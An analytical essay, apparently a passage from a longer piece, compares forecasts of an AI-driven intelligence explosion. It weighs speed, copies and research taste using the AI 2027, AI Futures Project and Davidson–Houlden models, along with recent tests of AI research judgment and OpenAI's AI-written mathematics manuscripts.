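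Kokotajlo and Lifland also expected a lot of room because they thought efficiency figures understate past progress. The researcher Tom Davidson estimated the returns to software research mainly from efficiency, meaning how much less compute newer algorithms need to match an older AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland wanted to ask instead how much compute the older algorithms would need to match a newer AI. If no amount would be enough, as the two believed was true of a human playing against a chess program, the gain is infinite and efficiency figures miss it. Davidson doubled his estimate to allow for this. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that was too little, though they conceded that gains are harder to measure their way.

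### Results that nobody can foresee

Better judgment can't help with results that are impossible to predict. Suppose one in five of the best researchers' experiments teaches them something useful. A researcher who could foresee every outcome would skip the other four and learn five times as much per experiment. If chance made even the most promising experiments fail half the time, better judgment could increase learning per experiment by at most a factor of 2.5.

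A thousandfold gain can't come from avoiding failures, then, unless the best researchers now waste 999 out of every 1,000 experiments. Most of it would have to come from experiments worth far more than any that people think of, or from learning the answer without running the experiment. The post *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* describes the second possibility: "With enough research taste, you don't need to do experiments at all". A researcher would infer from past experiments how to build the next design.

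That might work for a while. The records of past experiments at a large AI company probably support many conclusions that nobody has drawn. But as Hutter pointed out about fast minds, a given amount of information supports only so many conclusions, and old experiments on small models may not contain the information needed to predict how a new design behaves at a larger scale. How much of a company's research can be predicted from its past experiments is an empirical question, and the thousandfold guess depends on the answer as much as on the shape of the human range.

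### When better taste speeds up its own improvement

An intelligence explosion requires AIs to improve at an increasing pace, not just to have room to improve beyond the best researcher. The AI Futures Project calls one way this could happen a taste-only singularity. In this scenario, AI already does all of the research, and each doubling of its speed takes less time than the last solely because its taste improves, without more chips or better coding.

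The forecasters concentrated on taste because better coding can speed up research only so much. In the AXRP interview, Lifland recalled that unlimited coding labour would make research something like 15 times as fast in the model if taste stayed the same. The gains from better taste aren't capped in this way until taste nears its own limit, because the model defines fivefold better taste as getting five times as much value from each experiment.

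Whether the singularity happens depends on two numbers:

- When software becomes ten times as efficient, the AI's taste becomes 10^m times as good.
- To make software ten times as efficient, the total amount of research done so far has to grow by a factor of 10^β.

A high β means that new ideas quickly become harder to find. The condition for a taste-only singularity is

m > β

In words, taste has to improve faster than the supply of easy ideas runs out. The two numbers also determine how long each doubling takes compared with the last:

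ratio = 2^(β/m − 1)

In the model's median case, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so the condition fails. Doubling the AI's taste requires software about 16 times as efficient, which in turn requires cumulative research to grow 2.4-fold. The next doubling therefore takes 2.4 times as much new research as the last. An AI with twice the taste does this research twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1.2 times as long.

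Ten doublings would make taste about 1,000 times as good, which is all the improvement that Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed was possible. Small differences in the ratio add up over that many doublings.

| Case | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | 0.7 | About 3 months |
| m equal to β | 1 | 10 months |
| AI Futures Model, median | 1.2 | 26 months |

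With Lifland's settings, the doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in AI 2027. These percentages refer to taste alone. In the full model, the limits of taste eventually slow progress, but growing chip supplies and better coding also speed it up, so in some simulations AI can reach superintelligence quickly without a taste-only singularity.

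The forecasters estimated β from the history of AI software. They had no direct measurements of m, so they multiplied the gap between median and top researchers, taken mostly from surveys, by the speed at which AIs had passed through the human range in other fields. An error in the gap therefore also affects this calculation. If half of the gap on a logarithmic scale is luck, m falls by half and, with everything else unchanged, each doubling takes 2.9 times as long as the last instead of 1.2 times.

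Other fields are also a questionable guide to the speed, since many of the skills AIs have mastered, such as board games, come with quick and reliable feedback. Lifland said the most important thing to find out was how fast taste improves as AIs become more capable, and that hardly anyone had studied it, at least in public.

### How well do AIs judge research now?

A few tests compare AI judgment with human judgment at a single point in time. In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues took pairs of competing AI research ideas from published papers and asked human experts and AI models which idea had scored better on benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, a model they had trained on earlier results, which could also look up papers, was right 64% of the time. The 25 human experts were right 49% of the time, and leading models without the special training also did no better than chance.

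This is the most direct sign so far that judgment can be better than that of human experts, because the trained model found patterns they missed. But the improvement is small, since picking the better of two ideas 64% of the time instead of 49% gives only 1.3 times as many good choices. The test also used ideas that other people had already thought of and considered worth trying, which leaves out much of what a good researcher contributes.

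Judging an idea before anyone has tried it can be misleading. In another 2025 study, Chenglei Si and colleagues had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out an idea from either a language model or a human expert. Reviewers who saw only the ideas had preferred the model's. When reviewers judged the finished projects, scores fell more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

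In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton built Anthropic's benchmark of expert preferences. They had a Claude model write 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers scored them. Before discussing the proposals, two researchers agreed on which of two was better only 53% of the time. The benchmark therefore uses 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher, after a discussion with a colleague, felt strongly confident and gave the two clearly different scores. Other researchers agreed with those choices 77% of the time.

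The best AI, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, narrowly above chance, and none of the other models did clearly better than guessing. Longer thinking helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest setting, but didn't consistently help the other models. Some of their errors had little to do with research. Models sometimes reversed their choice when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order, and they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it.

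Claude Opus 5 was among the models near chance, although it had matched experts in P-Zero Research's preliminary tests, where tasks have verifiable answers. Apparently a model can judge well when answers can be checked and still fail to predict what experts will like. The experts often disagreed, so the low score may reflect them as much as the model. Their disagreement is also hard to reconcile with a large, easily recognised gap in taste between researchers. But all the proposals came from one model, and the researchers had between six months and four years of experience, so the study may have included neither brilliant ideas nor the people best able to spot them.

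The post *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* draws that conclusion from its own test, TastyBench, which avoids expert opinion by ranking papers by how quickly they gather citations. But like *Proof of Time*, the test partly rewards predicting what will be popular.

### Two research questions that AI agents could not answer

Choosing between proposals is only part of research taste. Kirgis and colleagues tested whole projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two strong, unpublished submissions to the NeurIPS conference, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

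The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended much the same way. On the milestone ladders, these agents were much closer to an Automated Coder than to an AI with the taste of a top researcher.

Two projects is a very small sample, and the graders may have favoured their own approach to the question. Researchers also usually have much longer than six days, so the agents might have run out of time. Kirgis and colleagues would have to repeat the test with several time limits to tell whether the agents lacked time or judgment. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since July. Still, this test is closer to the work of a SAR than any multiple-choice test of taste is, and the agents failed at the part that forecasters expect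 to matter most.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

AI has gone much further in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model wrote most of the manuscripts. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, they include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and a claimed answer to a 1940s question about operator algebras.

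Many of the proofs still need checking. In the latest figures, from Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a machine-checked proof in Lean. An OpenAI representative said the company had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and that it has revised 14 others.

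Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Lean can rule out errors in the reasoning, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters.

If most of the results hold up, they could reflect either better judgment or more search. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each of the 372 groups corresponds to one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems. Trying thousands of problems and keeping the successes doesn't require judgment about which problems to work on, and a large company can do it far more easily than a mathematician who has to choose one problem and spend a year on it.

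Within each problem, however, the model doesn't seem to have searched very much. The average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. Even if every failure took as much computation as a success, the total would be about 32 hours per group of results. By comparison, ten thousand agents working for the 88 hours that OpenAI reported for its Navier–Stokes proof would use a century of agent time. Getting results with so little computation suggests that the model is good at choosing which lines of argument to follow. The Erdős benchmark also suggests that search isn't the main factor, since extra tokens didn't let GPT-5.6 Sol match GPT-6 Astra.

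OpenAI could test this by giving an older model the same 4,000 problems and ten or a hundred times as much computation. If the older model solved most of the same problems, the new one would mainly be faster. Outsiders can't run the comparison because OpenAI has not published the problems that its model failed to solve, an omission Sutherland criticised.

Finding a proof is also different from choosing a question. Some of the questions in the manuscripts were very specific or went against what experts believed. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't respond when *Scientific American* asked. If the model did choose its own questions, experts could judge its taste by which of them turn out to be worth asking. That may take years, and the way the manuscripts are written makes the questions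 harder to judge. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one mathematician found a manuscript on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

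## Where do forecasts mix the three up, and does it matter?

OpenAI's mathematical results could reflect better judgment or more search, and outsiders can't yet tell which. Forecasters face the same difficulty in advance, and many avoid it by using one number for everything AI adds to research, whether through speed, copies or judgment. That number can be accurate today and still be a poor guide to later progress, because the three kinds of gain have different limits.

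### Three ways to reach the same multiplier

The definition of AI 2027's progress multiplier leaves open how AI speeds up research. With the exponents implied by Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), a company could reach the SAR's multiplier of 25 in three very different ways:

- Its researchers work about 280 times as fast as now.
- It has more than 20,000 times as many researchers, with the same speed and skill as now.
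- Its researchers are no faster or more numerous, but they learn 25 times as much from each experiment.

A company that now has 1,000 researchers would need more than 20 million to reach that point by numbers alone. To reach it by better judgment alone, its researchers' judgment would have to improve by nearly three times the gap between the median researcher and the best one.

Even research taste depends partly on the quantity of AIs as well as their quality. Kokotajlo and Lifland's rejected multiplier of 417 for the SAR included separate factors for "improved research taste via quantity" and "improved research taste via quality". The midpoints of the two ranges, on a logarithmic scale, are 4 and 2.7, so having more AIs think about each choice improved taste more than having better AIs did. In the estimate they kept, extra workers also improve decisions about what to try next.

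This could make the forecast for the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) too high. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied the SAR's 25 by ten to account for better judgment. If a large team of SARs already catches many of the mistakes that a researcher with better judgment would avoid, the two gains overlap, and multiplying them counts the overlap twice.

### What does a thousandfold gain buy?

Effective compute combines even more things in one number. Genewein and colleagues multiplied three yearly growth rates: 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. They rounded the product, 11.25, down to 10. If this growth continues to the end of the decade, effective compute will be about 1,000 times what it is now. Companies could use it to train larger models, run more agents or let each agent think for longer. Genewein and colleagues think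 the growth in ability could be linear, exponential or anything in between, and they don't assume that ability would also grow a thousandfold.

Forecasters also use "effective compute" to mean different things. In the AXRP interview, Lifland defined it as the computation used to train the leading AI, adjusted for better algorithms and data. This is a guide to how good the best model will be. Genewein and colleagues apply the term to the whole stock of hardware, which is a guide to how much work of any kind AI could do.

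An example in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) shows how much the choice matters. It describes a hypothetical company with 30,000 AIs, each as good as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Suppose better algorithms then increase the company's effective compute a thousandfold, with no new chips.

If the company uses the whole gain to run more copies, it has 30 million AIs of the same ability. Davidson and Houlden assume that n times as many researchers make progress n^0.3 times as fast, which gives a speedup of about 8. However, an algorithm that reduces the compute needed to train a model may not reduce the compute needed to run it by as much. They estimate that a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes running a model two to four times as efficient. At the low end, a thousandfold gain in training efficiency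 allows only 32 times as many copies, and the speedup is about 3.

If the whole gain goes into speed, each AI thinks 30,000 times as fast as a person. Davidson and Houlden use an exponent of 0.5 for speed, so research goes about 32 times as fast. But a company probably couldn't turn the whole gain into speed. Davidson and Houlden cite Ryan Greenblatt's guess that a millionfold gain in effective compute would make AIs only four times as fast, while also providing 1,000 times as many copies and much greater ability.

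The company could also train a better model and run it at the same speed and in the same numbers. In the AI Futures Project's median case, a thousandfold gain makes research taste about 5.5 times as good. Davidson and Houlden's assumptions imply far more. Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling a model's effective training compute is equivalent to running four times as many copies of the old model. Ten doublings, or about a thousandfold gain, would then be equivalent to running about a million times as many copies, for a speedup of about 63.

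| Use of the thousandfold gain | Resulting workforce | Speedup of research | What the calculation assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More copies | 1 million to 30 million AIs, same speed and ability | 3 to 8 | Exponent of 0.3 for numbers; how far running costs fall |
| Faster copies | 30,000 AIs at 30,000 times human speed | 32 | Exponent of 0.5 for speed; the whole gain can become speed |
| Better model, AI Futures Project's median | 30,000 AIs with 5.5 times the taste | 5.5 | Taste keeps improving at the same rate above the human range |
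| Better model, Davidson and Houlden's conversion | 30,000 AIs worth a million times as many of the old ones | 63 | Each doubling in training is worth two doublings of copies; exponent of 0.3 |

Every speedup in the table and the order of the rows depend on guesses. The two figures for a better model differ elevenfold, partly because the AI Futures Project's figure covers only taste, while Davidson and Houlden's covers everything a better model does better. Davidson and Houlden's conversion also describes a single doubling, and it may not hold when applied ten times in a row.

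### Measuring progress downward or upward

A third number, r, is meant to show whether AI research will accelerate once AIs do all of it. It is the number of times the AIs' output doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r stays constant, each doubling of the AIs' contribution to the pace takes this long compared with the last:

ratio = 2^(1/r − 1)

This is the formula for the taste-only singularity, with r in place of m ÷ β. If r is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. If r is 0.6, each takes about 1.6 times as long, so progress slows down.

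It is hard to decide what counts as output. Davidson mainly measured progress by how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old AI. The saved compute can run more copies of an AI with the same ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland preferred to measure how much more compute the old algorithm would need to match the new AI.

Suppose an old algorithm scores 20 points on some test with one unit of compute and gains 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. A new one scores 30 points with one unit and gains 10 for each tenfold increase. The new algorithm needs only a tenth of a unit to score 20, so progress is tenfold when measured downward. The old algorithm needs a hundred units to score 30, so progress is a hundredfold when measured upward. If total research effort grew tenfold between the two algorithms, r is 1 by the downward measure and 2 by the upward one. If the old algorithm's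 score levels off at 28, it never reaches 30, and the upward measure is infinite.

Kokotajlo and Lifland put r at about 4, while Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and 1.2 in later work. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated their value from their guess that people would need five years to improve an AI from the median researcher's level to the best one's, not from measurements of algorithms. A guess of ten years would have given 2.3. The AI Futures Project later reported that AI 2027's model had in effect used values of 2.77 and 1.56 at different points.

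Kokotajlo and Lifland thought they disagreed with Davidson mainly about how to count new abilities. Davidson and Houlden's later paper suggests that counting explains less of the disagreement than Kokotajlo and Lifland thought. It starts from Epoch AI's estimate of how efficiency improved in image recognition, then adjusts it five times.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Efficiency gains in training image-recognition models | 1.4 |
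| Doubled, because a better model is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Raised for improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting | 4 |
| Lowered because the compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Lowered because researchers no longer get larger hardware to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Lowered because returns get worse as software improves | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden also reached 4 after adding quality and later improvements, but their final value is lower because they then adjusted for fixed hardware and harder discoveries.

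Whether r ends above or below 1 still depends on quality. Without the doubling, the same steps give an r of about 0.6, and progress slows down. Davidson and Houlden chose the factor of 2 as a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested about 2.5. With a factor of 1.7, r ends at about 1.0, and with 2.5 it ends at 1.5.

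Their factor of 2 estimates how many copies of an old model a better one is worth, not how much compute the old algorithm would need to produce the better model. So it isn't an upward measurement either. The first number could be small even when the second is infinite, for example if the new ability hardly helps with research.

As a check, Davidson and Houlden estimated r from running costs alone, ignoring better abilities. They got 1 to 2 and concluded that r was still fairly likely to be above 1. But this check leaves out the last three steps in the table, and if those apply equally, the range falls to roughly 0.3 to 0.6. The case for acceleration therefore depends on better models being worth considerably more than extra copies.

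### Discoveries that have no multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland conceded that the progress multiplier is infinite for discoveries that people could never make. Only greater quality can produce an infinite multiplier, because a finite gain in speed or numbers would just let the same kind of people find sooner what they would have found anyway.

This is a problem for their method as well as the definition. To forecast each step, they divided the time people would need by the multiplier. If a step requires a discovery beyond human ability, both numbers are infinite and the division has no answer, even if AIs could complete the step in a month.

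Their multiplier of a million could be a harmonic mean across fields, which averages the reciprocals. It can't be an ordinary average, which would be infinite because the multiplier is infinite in fields where AI can make progress and people can't. The harmonic mean stays finite because the reciprocal of infinity counts as zero. It comes to a million if AI is a thousand times as fast as people in one field out of every thousand and people can make no progress in the other 999. By this measure, the multiplier could rise from a thousand to a million without AI becoming any faster in the fields where people can make progress.

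METR's time horizon can also become infinite, but for a different reason. In the AXRP interview, Lifland argued that AI will eventually beat the best human at tasks of every length, and that no finite horizon could describe such an AI. An AI with the best expert's skill in every field and ten times the speed would qualify, even if it made no discovery beyond human reach. So an infinite time horizon is much weaker evidence of quality superintelligence than an infinite multiplier is.

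### The case for a single scale

If someone only wants to know how fast research is going, it doesn't matter what makes it fast. A constant multiplier of 25 produces the same amount of progress by the same date, whether it comes from speed, copies or judgment. A company can also trade one form for another, since it can use a better algorithm either to run more copies or to train a better model. Bostrom argued that, in the long run, each form could create the others.

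In Davidson and Houlden's model, any improvement that speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies counts as one doubling of software. They describe ability as an "abstract scalar", meaning a single number. Improvements can share this scale without being alike, just as economists add cars and haircuts together by their prices. A single scale lets Davidson and Houlden use historical data on efficiency and on the number of researchers, whereas nobody has comparable data on research taste.

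Forecasts are fairly consistent in how they convert researchers' speed into numbers of researchers. Doubling speed has the same effect as multiplying the number of researchers by about 3.2 with Davidson and Houlden's exponents, 3.4 with AI 2027's and, for coding, 4 in the AI Futures Model. These are forecasters' estimates, not measurements, but the differences between them are too small to change a forecast much.

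The rate for converting quality into numbers is far less certain. The AI Futures Project called parallel workers "a much less natural unit than research taste quality". With Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 0.3 for numbers, the SIAR's tenfold gain from better judgment is equivalent to having about 2,000 times as many copies. But they considered exponents from 0.15 to 0.6, which give multiples from 4.6 million down to 46.

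Davidson and Houlden had to make another such conversion to compare their forecast with AI 2027's. Their model starts with what they call ASARA, a workforce in which 30 AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace every researcher at a company with no change in average skill. To express the distance from ASARA to SIAR in years of progress, they reasoned as follows:

1. The median researcher at a leading AI company is about the 1,000th best in the world, so the gap between the median and the best is a thousandfold improvement in rank.
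2. An SIAR is two such gaps above the best human, which makes a millionfold improvement in rank.
3. The best human ranks about 100 times higher than ASARA, so the whole distance is a hundred-millionfold improvement.
4. By Greenblatt's guess, that takes a millionfold gain in effective compute, or about six years of progress at recent rates.

They called this very rough. The second step is the most doubtful, because it assumes that equal gains in skill always bring equal improvements in rank. That holds for a power law but not for the lognormal distribution that Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, an SIAR is nine above it, and its rank is about 10^16 times better than the best researcher's, not a million times better. At Greenblatt's rate, the distance from ASARA would then be nearly 14 years of progress.

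AI 2027 covers that distance in about eight months. Davidson and Houlden's model gives roughly a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than AI 2027's median forecast, but this comparison relies on the six-year figure. With 14 years, the same forecast would look much more extreme.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* objected that the model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs. The paper estimates that fundamental improvements to the brain's way of learning could make it 3 to 30 times as efficient, and the commenter asked why the figure couldn't be 300 or three million. Davidson agreed that this input, which came from asking people with relevant expertise to guess, was especially ungrounded, and that the true uncertainty was wider than in the simulations. But he thought there was real evidence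 about r and about how much less efficiently AIs learn than people do. He also argued that a simple, explicit model lets readers substitute their own numbers.

That is a good reason to publish the model. But readers who enter a different r still have to decide how many copies a better AI is worth, which the model can't calculate.

### When the source changes the forecast

The source of a speedup matters most when a company runs out of compute for experiments. Suppose two companies each have enough chips for 100 experiments a week, but their human staff could prepare only ten. The first company's AIs prepare 100 experiments and learn as much from each as people did. The second company's AIs prepare ten but learn ten times as much from each. Both have a multiplier of 10. If both increase their AI workforce tenfold, the first stays at 10 because it has no spare chips. The second can run 100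 experiments and reaches 100, as long as it has enough equally good ideas.

Counting better judgment as extra copies can hide this difference. In the production function that Whitfill and Wu used, a shortage of compute limits how much extra labour can help if the elasticity of substitution is below 1. A forecaster who treats better judgment as extra labour applies the same limit to it, even though better-chosen experiments yield more from the same compute. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1, so extra labour never stops helping in their model. With a lower elasticity, their method would probably understate the benefit of better judgment.

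Forecasters make a different error when they apply an average trade-off between speed and copies to every kind of work. If doubling speed is worth 3.2 times as many copies on average, it is worth less when a project has thousands of separate parts, and more when each decision depends on the last. Kokotajlo wrote in the AI Futures Project's post that he wanted to think more about such serial bottlenecks, because the model assumes that compute for experiments will be the main limit.

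Davidson and Houlden did test one serial delay, the time needed to train each new generation of AI. They assumed that each time the pace of software progress doubles, training runs must become half as long, which uses up one doubling of software. The delay changed their results by only a percentage point or two. However, they also assumed that a company can always use better software to shorten training runs. Each update to a model's weights depends on the one before, so there may be a limit to how much training can be shortened.

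A company makes a third kind of error if it declares a milestone based on total output alone. Suppose its AIs are as fast and numerous as SARs but have only the research taste of the company's ordinary researchers. By AI 2027's estimates, running about 17 times as many copies would make up for the weaker taste and give the company the same multiplier of 25 that SARs would, even though its AIs would still not be SARs.

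A forecaster who took the announcement at face value would expect an SIAR in a little under four months, the median in AI 2027. But the AIs would first have to reach the level of the best researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought would take people about five years. At 25 times the human pace, that would add about two and a half months, and more if the company can't find a fast way to train better taste.

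ASARA could cause the same confusion, because a company can reach it with AIs of average skill. Davidson and Houlden's conversion places ASARA about a year and a half below the level of the best human researcher, at recent rates of progress. OpenAI would have to compare the experiments its planned automated AI researcher chooses with those its best human researchers choose, given the same compute, to show which of the two levels the system had reached.
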